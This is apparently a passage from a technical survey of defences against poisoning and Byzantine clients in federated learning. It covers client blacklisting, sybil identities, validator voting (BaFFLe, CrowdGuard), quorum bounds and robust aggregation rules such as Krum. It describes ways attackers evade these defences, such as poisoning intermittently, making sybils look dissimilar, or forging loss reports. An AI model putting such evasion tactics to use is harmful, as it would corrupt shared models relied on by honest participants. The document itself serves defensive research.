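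In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) have the server learn a weight for each client. In each round, the server makes a trial version of the global model, and the clients report their losses on it. A low reported loss raises a client's weight, as does agreement between the client's gradient (the direction in which it would move the model) and the weighted average of all the clients' gradients. The server then keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest weights and caps each one's weight.

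In their threat model, a malicious client may send any gradient and claim any loss. In one test, 40% of the clients carried out what the paper calls an inverse gradient attack, and the server consistently suppressed their weights. But the server can observe gradients directly, so this result does not show how well the method handles false losses. AADD with self-reports could use only the claimed accuracies.

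In other systems, a client can gain influence by claiming a high loss, because the server uses the figure differently. *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) tested two methods, AFL and q-FedAvg, that give more weight to clients with high losses so that the model works well for everyone. A single malicious client inflated its loss, either by adding a constant or by multiplying it. With an added constant, on the Adult dataset, both methods performed almost as badly as the worst case, a model trained only on the attacker's group.

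Even researchers who attack such scoring systems often do not forge the reports. *Fairis* (2026) studies systems that give more weight to clients whose fairness score (a measure of how differently a model treats two groups) is close to the overall score. The attacker trains its model to have a score close to the overall one and reports it truthfully. This is in one way worse for the server than forgery, because even a perfect check of the report would find nothing wrong. However, the attacker is limited to models with such a score, whereas a forger can send any model.

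*Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) considers clients that misreport how much each participant has contributed. In one of its schemes, a client cannot influence its own score, but it can lower the scores of others by reporting values that are too low. The paper suggests replacing the sum of the reports with a median, which limits framing as it does in the AADD example.

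### Three flags in ten rounds

A single flag is weak evidence, so Valadi and colleagues' server bans a client only after three flags in the last ten rounds. If each round were an independent trial, the effect would be large. Let $q$ be the probability of a flag in any one round. The probability of at least three flags in ten rounds is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{10-j}$$

In the random-label results, $q$ is 16/32 = 0.5 for a poisoned client, and $P$ is 94.5%. For an honest client, $q$ is 3/128 = 0.023, and $P$ is 0.14%. The server has about a 1.1% chance of banning at least one of eight honest clients within ten rounds. So even with a test that misses half of the poisoned updates, the server would ban nearly all poisoned clients and almost no honest ones.

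But the rounds are not independent, as the lazy clients show. The server flagged them 6 times out of 32, so $q$ is 0.19 and the formula gives each of them a 28% chance of a ban within ten rounds. Yet the server caught both in the third round, because all six flags came in the first three rounds. Early in training, one round improves a model a lot, so a client that returns the old model falls far behind. Later, a round adds little, and the old model scores about as well as the new ones. A client that trains honestly for three rounds and then becomes lazy would probably never receive a flag. Valadi and colleagues suggest making clients train for longer in each round, which would widen the gap between the old model and the new ones.

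Other attacks have a different pattern. In the second test with altered pixels, the server flagged both clients in the first round, missed them in rounds two to five, presumably because the margin was wide early on, and caught them in every round after that. It would have banned them in the seventh round.

An attacker who knows the rule can also poison its update in only two of every ten rounds and behave honestly in the rest. It will then never collect three flags in ten rounds unless one of its honest rounds triggers a false alarm. Two rounds in ten may be enough, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single round.

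The assumption also fails for honest clients when data are heterogeneous. A hospital with unusual patients does not have an independent 2% chance of being flagged each round, so three flags are little more evidence of poisoning than one.

The time limit matters too, because a counter that never resets will eventually ban a client that has occasional false alarms if training lasts long enough. AntiFLipper's counter never resets, and Rahman and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against isolated bad rounds, not as proof that the method can handle heterogeneous data. If an honest client had AADD's false-alarm rate of 3 in 128 and the alarms were independent, it would have about a one in three chance of collecting six false alarms in 200 rounds. AntiFLipper's real rate may be very different.

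### What a ban costs

Valadi and colleagues tested the ban once, on the lazy clients. With the ban, the final model's accuracy was 1.14 points below the baseline, compared with 1.01 points below without it. They concluded that blacklisting would not improve the global model and attributed the result to the loss of the two banned clients' training data.

Neither the conclusion nor the explanation is convincing. The two results differ by 0.13 points, but the baseline varied by about 0.2 points over four runs, so one run of each kind cannot show which is better. The missing data cannot explain the gap, because a lazy client does not train, and the model learns nothing from its images whether the server bans it or not. If anything, the ban should have helped a little, because the server no longer averaged two zero updates with the eight real ones.

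*BF-Meta* (2024) reports a clearer benefit. Its server blacklists lazy clients as soon as they upload repeated parameters, and the global model's accuracy then rises again. When a large share of clients were lazy, plain averaging did not converge. The server compares the parameters directly, so a lazy client has no accuracy report to forge, although it could disguise its copy with random noise.

A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken flag because it also removes the honest client's data, as Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *PoCQ*. The damage may not show in the overall accuracy. If only the banned hospital has records of a disease that makes up 1% of the test cases, a model that misses all of those cases can still score 99%.

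AADD would probably make such mistakes. Valadi and colleagues tested it only on homogeneous data and name heterogeneous data as its other weak point. A client with only two of the ten classes may never score above 20%, so once the other clients pass about 40%, the server would flag it in every round and ban it after three.

Abed and colleagues therefore permanently ban clients only for misconduct that no honest participant could produce, such as submitting an exact copy of another client's update. They suspend clients temporarily for statistical anomalies, which honest participants with unusual data can also cause. By this rule, low accuracy would never justify a permanent ban, however often it occurred, but a forged accuracy could if someone can prove the forgery. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) also uses a graded penalty,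 for clients that misstate their dataset size. The server first warns the client and excludes it only if it continues.

Another option is to make a suspected client less likely to take part. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025), the server judges each round by the average loss that clients report for the new global model. If the loss has risen by more than 25%, the server discards the round and multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in it by 0.85. After a good round, it multiplies the participating clients' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with a lower reputation are less likely to be selected. Honest clients that trained alongside an attacker lose some reputation but soon recover it, which a ban would not allow.

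The recovery also helps attackers. Since 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02, one good round makes up for a bad one, so a client that alternates between poisoning and honest training returns to full reputation every time. A client can also get honest clients penalized by reporting a false loss. In the experiments, nine clients reported a loss at the start of each round. If eight of them report 1.0 and the previous average was 1.0, the ninth can get the round discarded by reporting anything above 3.25, and everyone who trained in it loses reputation. The false report also gets that client selected for training, because the server picks the clients with the highest losses. Assumpcao and Villas tested random noise and reversed updates, but not false losses.

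### Returning under a new name

A ban applies to an identity, and identities can be cheap. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) estimates their cost by assuming that an attacker can buy control of a hacked device, such as a traffic camera or router, for $1, and that 1% of these devices run the application that takes part in the training. The attacker would have to buy 10,000 devices for $10,000 to control 100 genuine clients, but only 100 devices for $100 to run 100 fake clients, which have no real data.

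Compromised genuine clients do more damage than the same number of fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, using the median of the updates as a defence. When 20% of the clients were malicious, the model's accuracy fell to 10.6% if they were all compromised genuine clients and to 32.8% if they were all fake. In a mixed attack, the attacker compromised three genuine clients, trained a generator on their images, and gave the synthetic images it produced to 247 fake clients to help them craft their updates. This brought the accuracy down to 11.7% and cost $300, compared with $20,000 for the attack that used only genuine clients.

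At these prices, a ban may achieve little in an open system. If the server flags a poisoned client in half of the rounds, the third flag comes after six rounds on average. At a dollar per fake client, an attacker could keep one in the system permanently for about 17 cents a round. A compromised genuine client costs $100 to replace, so banning one costs the attacker more. With 1,000 clients and 25 chosen at random per round, as in these experiments, the three-flag rule would rarely apply, because the chance that the server picks a given client three or more times in ten rounds is about 0.16%.

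Because fake clients are cheap to create, framing honest clients is cheap too. In the third round of AADD, the margin is still 10.5 points, so two liars cannot frame any of eight honest clients at 70%. But five fake clients that claim 100% bring the average of the 13 reports to 81.5% and the bar to 71%, so the server flags all eight honest clients. At a dollar per device, this attack costs five dollars, and the fake clients need neither data nor a working model.

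The server can try to recognise several identities that belong to the same attacker, known as sybils. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* does this with a defence called FoolsGold, which relies on sybils tending to send similar updates because they share a goal. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far and compares the directions of these sums using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A client's weight is roughly one minus its highest similarity to any other client. Two sybils with a similarity of 0.95 would each start with a weight of 0.05, and a final step that exaggerates the differences between weights reduces this to zero.

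FoolsGold also has a step that protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. FoolsGold needs no test data, accuracy reports or estimate of the number of attackers, and it becomes more reliable as the number of sybils grows. In one experiment with 990 sybils and ten honest clients, the sybils tried to make the model classify the digit 1 as a 7, and FoolsGold largely prevented it. A rule based on average accuracy would fail in that setting because the sybils would determine the average.

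FoolsGold is weakest against a single attacker, because it looks for clients whose updates resemble each other. This is a problem for blacklisting, because an attacker that returns under a new name after each ban may use only one identity at a time. The server could compare newcomers with the update history of banned clients, but it might then ban an honest newcomer whose data is similar to a banned client's. FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients by mistake, as it did in one test with a single attacker on network traffic data. It cannot work with secure aggregation, because it compares individual updates.

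An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can try to make its sybils look different from each other. Two sybils could add the same random noise to their updates with opposite signs, so that the updates look dissimilar but the noise cancels in the sum. The server can counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most for the model's answers. The attacker can also calculate how similar the sybils are and have them send poisoned updates only when the similarity is low enough, and noise otherwise. With a very strict limit on similarity (0.01), the attacker needed at least ten sybils for every honest client that opposed it, whereas without FoolsGold the sybils only have to outnumber those clients. The defence makes the attack more expensive, but at a dollar per identity, ten sybils are still much cheaper than one compromised genuine client.

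## Client votes on the model and the quorum they need

If ten clients vote on the same model, the honest ones can outvote a single liar, which is impossible when each client reports only on itself. The server still cannot check an individual vote, because each validator tests the model on private data. It relies instead on correct votes outnumbering wrong ones, so it has to know how many validators may lie or make mistakes before the vote gives the wrong result.

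### Validators test small groups of updates

*Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early defence of this kind. The server divides the round's updates into random groups and averages each group into a sub-model. It then sends each sub-model to a few validators who did not contribute to it. In one configuration, 50 clients train in a round, their updates form ten sub-models of five updates each, and three validators test each sub-model. Testing sub-models takes less work than testing every update, and validators see an average instead of one client's model. The server can also add noise to the sub-models to hide who took part.

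Grouping also makes some backdoors easier to notice. An attacker usually enlarges its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. In a group of five, an update large enough to outweigh 49 others ruins the sub-model's accuracy on ordinary examples. The attacker can instead choose a size that suits a group of five, but the nine other sub-models then dilute the backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues decided against asking validators how many examples a sub-model classified correctly, since a malicious validator could claim any number it liked. Their validators only answer yes or no for each class. If $r$ of a sub-model's $e$ validators report a problem, the server multiplies the sub-model's weight by

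$$c = \max\left(v\left[1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right],\ 0\right)$$

with $v = 0.5$. One complaint halves the weight, and complaints from half of the validators reduce it to zero. With ten validators, $c$ is 0.47 after two complaints, 0.22 after four and zero after five. The formula must be meant to apply only from the first complaint onwards, because with three validators and no complaints it would give a sub-model no weight at all. In a test with one poisoned sub-model out of ten, halving its weight reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 15%, and a second complaint reduced it to 10%.

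The researchers calculated the risk from lying validators but did not test it experimentally. Suppose 100 clients train in a round, ten of them are malicious, and the server forms ten sub-models with three validators each. The probability that a sub-model contains one poisoned update and goes to three malicious validators is about 0.0003. Even one honest validator among the three would halve the sub-model's weight.

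False accusations are much easier. A clean sub-model has 90 possible validators, including all ten malicious clients. If those ten always complain, about 27% of clean sub-models lose half of their weight and another 3% lose all of it. The scheme does not penalize validators that complain without reason.

When clients hold heterogeneous data, the server must also choose validators by class, since a client without pictures of cars cannot judge how well a model recognises them. The server relies on each client to report which classes it has enough examples of, and malicious clients can lie. If four honest clients have examples of a rare class and two malicious clients falsely claim to have them, a third of the validators for that class are malicious.

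### How BaFFLe tests the global model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have clients vote on the global model itself. The server can then use secure aggregation, because neither it nor the validators need to see individual updates. Each round has five steps:

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model and picks $n$ validators at random.
2. It sends them the candidate and the most recent models that it has accepted.
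3. Each validator runs all of these models on its own data and counts their errors class by class.
4. It votes to reject the candidate if the errors have changed in an unusual way.
5. If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and goes back to the previous model.

The number $q$ is the quorum threshold. To save time, the clients that train in one round can also validate the model from the previous round.

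In step 3, the validator computes two error rates for each class $y$. One is the share of its examples that belong to $y$ but that the model assigns to another class, and the other is the share that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. The validator then subtracts the candidate's error rates from those of the previous model, which gives 20 differences for a ten-class task.

Suppose a validator has 200 images. The previous model misclassified 6 cars and wrongly called 4 images birds, while the candidate misclassifies 16 cars and wrongly calls 13 images birds. As a share of all 200 images, the car error has risen from 3% to 8% and the bird error from 2% to 6.5%. If the other 18 error rates have barely changed, this suggests that someone has taught the model to call some cars birds. The validator may notice this even if none of its images contain the backdoor's trigger, as long as the backdoor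 also changes how the model classifies ordinary images.

To decide whether a change is unusual, the validator treats the 20 numbers as a point and compares it with the points for earlier pairs of models. It uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 means the point fits in with them, and a much higher one means it stands apart. The validator votes to reject if the candidate's factor is above the average for the last few accepted models. As stated, this test is strict, since an ordinary clean model should exceed that average fairly often, but Andreina and colleagues report lower false-alarm rates than the rule would suggest.

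The test measures changes in error, so a validator with unusual data does not reject every model that has low accuracy on that data. But a validator can only detect changes in the classes its data contains. The test also needs a history of clean models. Andreina and colleagues argue that poisoning early in training matters little because an immature model does not retain a backdoor for long.

### Choosing the quorum threshold

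Suppose that $n_M$ of the $n$ validators are malicious and that every honest validator judges correctly. The malicious validators must not be able to reject a clean model on their own, so $q$ must be greater than $n_M$. The honest validators must be able to reject a poisoned model without help, so $q$ can be at most $n - n_M$. Together,

$$n_M < q \le n - n_M$$

A suitable $q$ exists only if fewer than half of the validators are malicious.

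Honest validators with little or unusual data also make mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the share of honest validators that judge correctly. In the worst case, a clean model receives rejecting votes from all malicious validators and from the honest ones that are wrong, and a poisoned model receives them only from the honest ones that are right. The condition becomes

$$n_M + (1-\rho)(n - n_M) < q \le \rho\,(n - n_M)$$

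A value of $q$ can satisfy this only if the left side is smaller than the right. Subtracting $(1-\rho)(n-n_M)$ from both sides gives $n_M < (2\rho - 1)(n - n_M)$, and collecting the terms in $n_M$ gives

$$\frac{n_M}{n} < \frac{2\rho - 1}{2\rho}$$

If honest validators are right only half of the time, the limit is zero and the vote cannot tolerate any liars.

Andreina and colleagues give the same condition for $q$, but they describe $\rho$ as the share of honest validators that judge wrongly. The formula works only if $\rho$ is the share that judges correctly.

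The condition is also more optimistic than it looks because it uses the average number of mistakes. The last two columns of this table show how often a vote of ten validators would fail if every malicious validator lied and each honest one independently judged correctly with probability $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | Limit on $n_M/n$ | Most liars allowed | Valid $q$ | Clean model rejected | Poisoned model accepted |
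|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 5 or 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 4 | 5 | 47% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 3 | 5 | 56% | 24% |

With four liars and $q = 5$, the vote rejects a clean model if any of the six honest validators is wrong, which happens in 47% of votes at $\rho = 0.9$. The number of liars therefore needs to stay well below the limit. With one liar and the same $\rho$, the vote rejects a clean model about 0.8% of the time and accepts a poisoned one about 0.1% of the time.

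The number of malicious validators also varies from round to round, because the server picks validators at random. If 20% of a large population of clients are malicious, about 3.3% of ten-validator groups will have at least five malicious members, enough to reject any model when $q = 5$. About 0.6% will have at least six, and a poisoned model then passes even if every honest validator rejects it. An attacker can improve these odds by registering more fake clients, which can also vote.

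More recent systems use other thresholds. In *FIDELIS* (2025), clients vote on each individual update, which needs more than 50% of the votes to be accepted. *FIDELIS* assumes that malicious clients do not form a majority, but this is enough only if honest clients make no mistakes. With four malicious clients out of ten, one honest mistake could discard a clean update, and two could let a poisoned one through.

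*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) gives clients with better reputations more voting weight. Approving votes must make up at least 67% of the total weight to accept the result of a training round, and 90% to change the protocol. BaFFLe instead sets a quorum for rejection. A stricter quorum for acceptance makes it easier to obstruct training. With ten equal voters, a 67% quorum requires seven approvals, so four voters can block a model, while under a 90% quorum two can. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* guarantees that the network cannot accept two conflicting models at once, but not that the model it accepts is clean.

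### BaFFLe's results

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,550, using moderately heterogeneous data. Ten clients trained and ten validated in each round. A single attacker tried to replace the global model with a poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned model classified cars in front of a striped background as birds, and on FEMNIST it classified one entire class as another. In the main tests, the global model was already more than 90% accurate, and the attacker attacked three times in 50 rounds.

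These results use $q = 5$ and a window of 20 earlier models. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the server and the clients.

| Who tested the model | Clean models rejected, CIFAR-10 | Clean models rejected, FEMNIST | Poisoned models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Server alone | 11.4–19.3% | 0–17.9% | 0% |
| Clients and server | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% |

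The server raised more false alarms when it decided alone than the client vote did, even though it had more data than any single client. The vote needed several validators to reject a model, so one validator's mistake did not decide the outcome.

The window's length mattered a great deal. With only ten earlier models, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, the clients alone missed between 20% and 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers also varied $q$ from 3 to 9. On CIFAR-10, low values caused slightly more false alarms and values above 7 let more attacks through, so they recommend 5 to 7. On FEMNIST, the choice made no difference because every validator noticed the attack, which is unsurprising when the model gets a whole class wrong.

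In another experiment, BaFFLe started running after about 500 rounds, when the model was still improving and the attacker had already attacked twice. The early backdoors faded, and BaFFLe caught all but one of the later attacks.

They also tested an attacker who knew the defence and adjusted its update until the poisoned model passed the test on the attacker's own data. Clients and server together caught every such attack. Clients alone missed 11% with one division of the data and none with the other two, while the server alone missed a third with two of the three divisions. Using many validators helps because the attacker cannot adjust its update to data it has never seen. But the rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each may come from only about nine attacks.

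None of these experiments included lying validators, which Andreina and colleagues account for only in their algebra. They report that most of the adaptive attacks received at least five rejecting votes, and they take five as the worst case. With $q = 5$, replacing one of those five validators with a malicious one would have let the poisoned model through.

From this worst case, the researchers estimate that a group of ten validators can include three liars. Here they do use $\rho$ for the share of honest validators that judge wrongly, set it to 0.5 and require $(1-\rho)(n - n_M) > n_M$, which gives $n_M < 3.33$. The condition ignores honest validators that reject clean models, so it holds only if none do. Even then, three liars are too many, because $q$ would have to be at least 4 and on average only 3.5 of the seven honest validators would notice the attack. With two liars, a $q$ of 3 or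 4 would work on average, but the recommended 5 to 7 would not.

### CrowdGuard and secure hardware

Even if all of BaFFLe's validators are honest, they will vote to accept a backdoored model if its answers to ordinary inputs do not change. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) therefore has validators examine individual models, including the outputs of their inner layers. The researchers argue that an attacker cannot add a backdoor without changing what happens inside the model.

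CrowdGuard keeps these models private with trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. A program in an enclave is isolated from the rest of the machine, and even the machine's administrator cannot read its memory. Another computer can verify which program an enclave is running before sending it anything, using a procedure called remote attestation. CrowdGuard uses enclaves on the server and every client, so neither the server's operator nor the validators can read the models.

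The enclave runs the correct program, but the client supplies the data, so a malicious client can still choose data that lead to the vote it wants. The same applies to self-reports, so secure hardware alone would not prevent the forgery with saved labels that defeats AntiFLipper.

Each enclave runs its client's data through all the models and records the output of every layer. It measures how far each model's outputs are from the global model's, and divides this by the same distance for the client's own model. It averages the results for each class and reduces them to one number per model. The enclave then uses statistical tests to look for a suspicious group or outlier among these numbers. If it finds one, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned and repeats the tests on the rest. The client's vote is a list of verdicts, one for each model.

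To combine these lists, the server divides them into two clusters by similarity and keeps the larger one, assuming that most clients are honest. It then adopts the most common list in that cluster. Rieger and colleagues compared this with simpler methods using 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The table shows the share of the nine poisoned models that each method detected. None of the methods rejected a clean model.

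| Votes | Majority vote on each model | First step only | Second step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded in the main experiment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As recorded, but two honest clients reject a clean model | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Liars accept everything, one honest client misses a poisoned model | 88.9% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Liars accept everything, two honest clients each miss one | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 100% |
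| Some liars accept everything, the others reject everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The majority vote fails in the third row because no quorum $q$ meets the condition. Nine of the 20 clients (45%) are malicious. When ten of the 11 honest clients judge a model correctly, $\rho$ is 10/11, and a valid quorum exists only if fewer than 45% of clients lie. The poisoned model receives ten votes to reject it, one short of a majority. CrowdGuard can still catch it because it compares whole lists of verdicts, and a client that accepts everything has a very different list from an honest client.

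Liars could instead copy the honest verdicts and change only the verdict on one poisoned model. Rieger and colleagues argue that the second step handles this, but the comparison does not include it. If the first step kept both groups and three honest clients each made a different mistake, only eight honest lists would match exactly. The nine liars would submit identical lists, so their list would win.

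CrowdGuard classified every model correctly in nearly all of the reported experiments, with up to 49% of clients malicious. The exception was the first round, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor did not take hold. Each client took about 30 seconds to check 20 models inside an enclave and 18 seconds on the same kind of processor without one. The researchers assume that the hardware is secure, although others have extracted data from enclaves.

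They also tested the older voting defences against an attacker who leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Against Zhao and colleagues' method, the backdoor worked on 100% of the chosen inputs. Against BaFFLe, it worked on 80%, the same as with no defence in the main experiment. This supports the criticism that validators who look only at a model's final answers can miss a carefully made backdoor. However, the comparison puts BaFFLe at a disadvantage, because the researchers started it at around round 100 with 30 clean rounds of history, whereas Andreina and colleagues had waited until the model was more stable.

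### From a rejected model to a blacklist

When BaFFLe rejects a model, the server cannot identify the client responsible because secure aggregation hides the individual updates. BaFFLe therefore produces no blacklist, and Rieger and colleagues point out that attackers who stay in the system can keep trying.

Repeated attempts can waste much of the honest clients' work. If 5% of clients are malicious and ten clients train in each round, about 40% of rounds include an attacker. If these attackers always poison their updates and BaFFLe always detects them, the server discards all of those rounds. Attackers can also keep trying until they get a favourable group of validators. In the earlier example with 20% malicious clients, the chance of drawing a group that would accept any poisoned model was 0.6% per round, or about 47% over 100 attempts.

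Testing smaller groups, as Zhao and colleagues do, narrows down the suspects. The server could form new groups every round and count how often each client's group is rejected. Suppose five of 50 clients poison every round, the server forms groups of five, and the validators are always right. The attackers' groups would be rejected every time, but an honest client would share a group with at least one attacker about 36% of the time. A rule that bans clients after three flags in ten rounds would have about a 76% chance of banning any given honest client. The server would need a much higher threshold, such as nine flags in ten rounds, and an attacker could stay below that by poisoning less often.

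In CrowdGuard, clients vote on individual models, so the server can trace each verdict to a client. But blacklisting clients based on such votes can fail badly, as Abed and colleagues found when they tested two other systems, VBFL and LBFL. In both, validators briefly retrain a client's model on their own data and vote according to how its accuracy changes. LBFL also factors in the dataset size and amount of training that the client reports. The experiments used medical images and 20 clients, four of them malicious, and tested five attacks on heterogeneous data.

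| System | Malicious clients excluded (of 20) | Honest clients excluded (of 80) | Share of exclusions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBFL | 12 | 25 | 32% |
| LBFL | 12 | 42 | 22% |
| PoCQ | 8 | 4 | 67% |

The totals add up the five runs and count any client excluded at some point. VBFL and LBFL excluded about twice to three and a half times as many honest clients as malicious ones. Even without an attack, VBFL rejected about 10% of honest updates and LBFL 81%. Abed and colleagues were comparing their own system, PoCQ, with competitors, although they say they gave the other two systems their most favourable workable settings for heterogeneous data.

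PoCQ's validators check whether an update's size and direction are similar to those of the other updates they have received, rather than measuring accuracy. Before revealing its update, each client publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it and the size of the change in each of the model's four weight matrices. Anyone can therefore repeat the size test and check a validator's vote against the result. A client that disputes the direction test can demand that the validator disclose the updates it used, and the network expels a validator whose vote contradicts the evidence.

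This makes it possible to blacklist lying validators, but an honest vote can still be wrong. On heterogeneous data, PoCQ missed every update from the LIE attack, which imitates the average honest update. These poisoned updates were closer to the typical direction than the honest ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 versus 0.23.

PoCQ can expose a false vote because other clients can repeat the calculation, but no one else can repeat an accuracy measurement made on a validator's private data. A server running BaFFLe could therefore identify suspicious validators only by how often they disagree with the majority, which would also flag honest validators with unusual data. If an honest validator judges correctly 75% of the time, its mistakes are independent and the majority is always right, a ban after three disagreements in ten votes would exclude it about 47% of the time.

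## How many dishonest clients the theory allows

Even if honest validators judge perfectly, a vote can fail once half of the validators are malicious, and the same limit applies when the server combines updates instead of votes. Theorems on Byzantine tolerance bound the harm that malicious clients can do below that limit. In a typical theorem, if at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, a particular rule for combining the updates gives a result close to what the honest clients alone would have produced. The theorem does not guarantee that the server will identify the malicious clients.

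It also assumes that the server is honest and sees each client's update, which rules out secure aggregation. An attacker must not be able to register new clients at will, because that would raise $f$. The honest updates must also resemble each other, which is the hardest condition to meet in federated learning.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average with fixed weights tolerates even one Byzantine client, because that client can move the result to any value, as client C could with the plain average.

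The server could instead pick the one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This works against one Byzantine client but not against two. Suppose four honest clients, A, B, D and E, send 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while C sends −50 and its accomplice F sends −9.5. The average of all six is −9.5, the same as F's update. The average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the updates, so the server picks F's.

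Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours only, and then picks the update with the lowest total. With five clients and $f = 1$, each update has two such neighbours:

| Client | Update | Nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
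| B | 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| C (malicious) | −4.0 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 19.36 + 21.16 = 40.52 |

The server picks D's 0.7. The honest clients' average is 0.625, and a plain average of all five would have been −0.3.

Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so ten clients can include at most three Byzantine ones. Under this condition, every update has at least one honest update among its nearest neighbours, so the attackers cannot form a group whose scores depend only on each other's updates.

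The proof also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from the same distribution, centred on the true gradient, and their typical distance from it to be a small fraction of the gradient's length. From the published formula, that fraction is about 14% for seven clients with two Byzantine ones, and about 5% for 100 clients with ten. Using more examples per step brings honest clients' updates closer to the true gradient only if their data is similar, because clients with different data have different gradients however many examples they use. The condition also becomes harder to meet late in training, when the gradient is short.

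If the conditions hold, the update Krum picks points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient. It may still come from a Byzantine client, since the proof only limits how far such an update can be from the true gradient. The server therefore has no grounds for blacklisting the clients Krum did not pick, most of whom are honest.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest values and averages the rest. In the example with five clients, the median is 0.6 and the trimmed mean is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.57.

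If fewer than half of the values come from Byzantine clients, the median lies within the range of the honest values. At least half of all the values are at or below the median, so at least one of those is honest, and the same is true of the values at or above it.

### Why half is the limit

Suppose that five of ten clients send +1 and the other five send −1. Either group could be honest, with the other group made up of attackers. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule it applies gives the same result. If that result is 0, it is wrong by 1 whichever group is honest. If the clients had sent +1,000 and −1,000, it would be wrong by 1,000. Tossing a coin to choose a group would not help, because the server would choose the attackers half of the time.

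The argument applies to every possible rule, but only if the server has no information except the updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition: without additional knowledge about the data, a rule can tolerate at most half of the clients being malicious. A server with a trusted dataset could try a step in each direction and keep the better model, even if nine of the ten clients were malicious.

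### What heterogeneous data do to the guarantee

Below one half, a good rule can limit the damage, but how much depends on how far the honest clients agree. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) expresses this in a definition that covers several earlier ones. A rule $R$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust, with $f < n/2$, if for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n - f$ clients

$$\left\|R(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2$$

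Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group's updates. The left side is the squared error of the result if $S$ is the honest group, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance within that group. A smaller $\kappa$ means a stronger guarantee. The inequality must hold for every possible group because the server does not know which clients are honest.

If all clients in $S$ send the same update, the variance is zero and the result must equal that update exactly. This has an awkward consequence. Suppose that eight of ten clients send 0, two send 1, and the server wants to tolerate two attackers. The two that sent 1 may be the attackers, so the result has to be 0. But they may also be honest hospitals with unusual patients, while two of the other eight are malicious. The honest average is then 2/8 = 0.25, the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so $\kappa$ must be at least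 1/3. The same calculation with general numbers gives

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

which grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$. Any rule that can ignore two attackers must also be able to ignore two honest clients that differ from the rest.

Common rules have weaker guarantees than this limit would allow. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, list formulas for them, which give these values of $\kappa$ for ten clients:

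| Byzantine clients | Lower limit | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

The Krum column is for a slightly different version of the rule, which allows four Byzantine clients out of ten. The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee of the three rules when there is one attacker. Krum has the best guarantee when there are four, but its squared error could still be 18 times the variance of the honest updates.

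The median can fail even without an attacker. If three honest clients with different data send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average moves each parameter by 1/3, but the median of each parameter is 0, so the model does not change.

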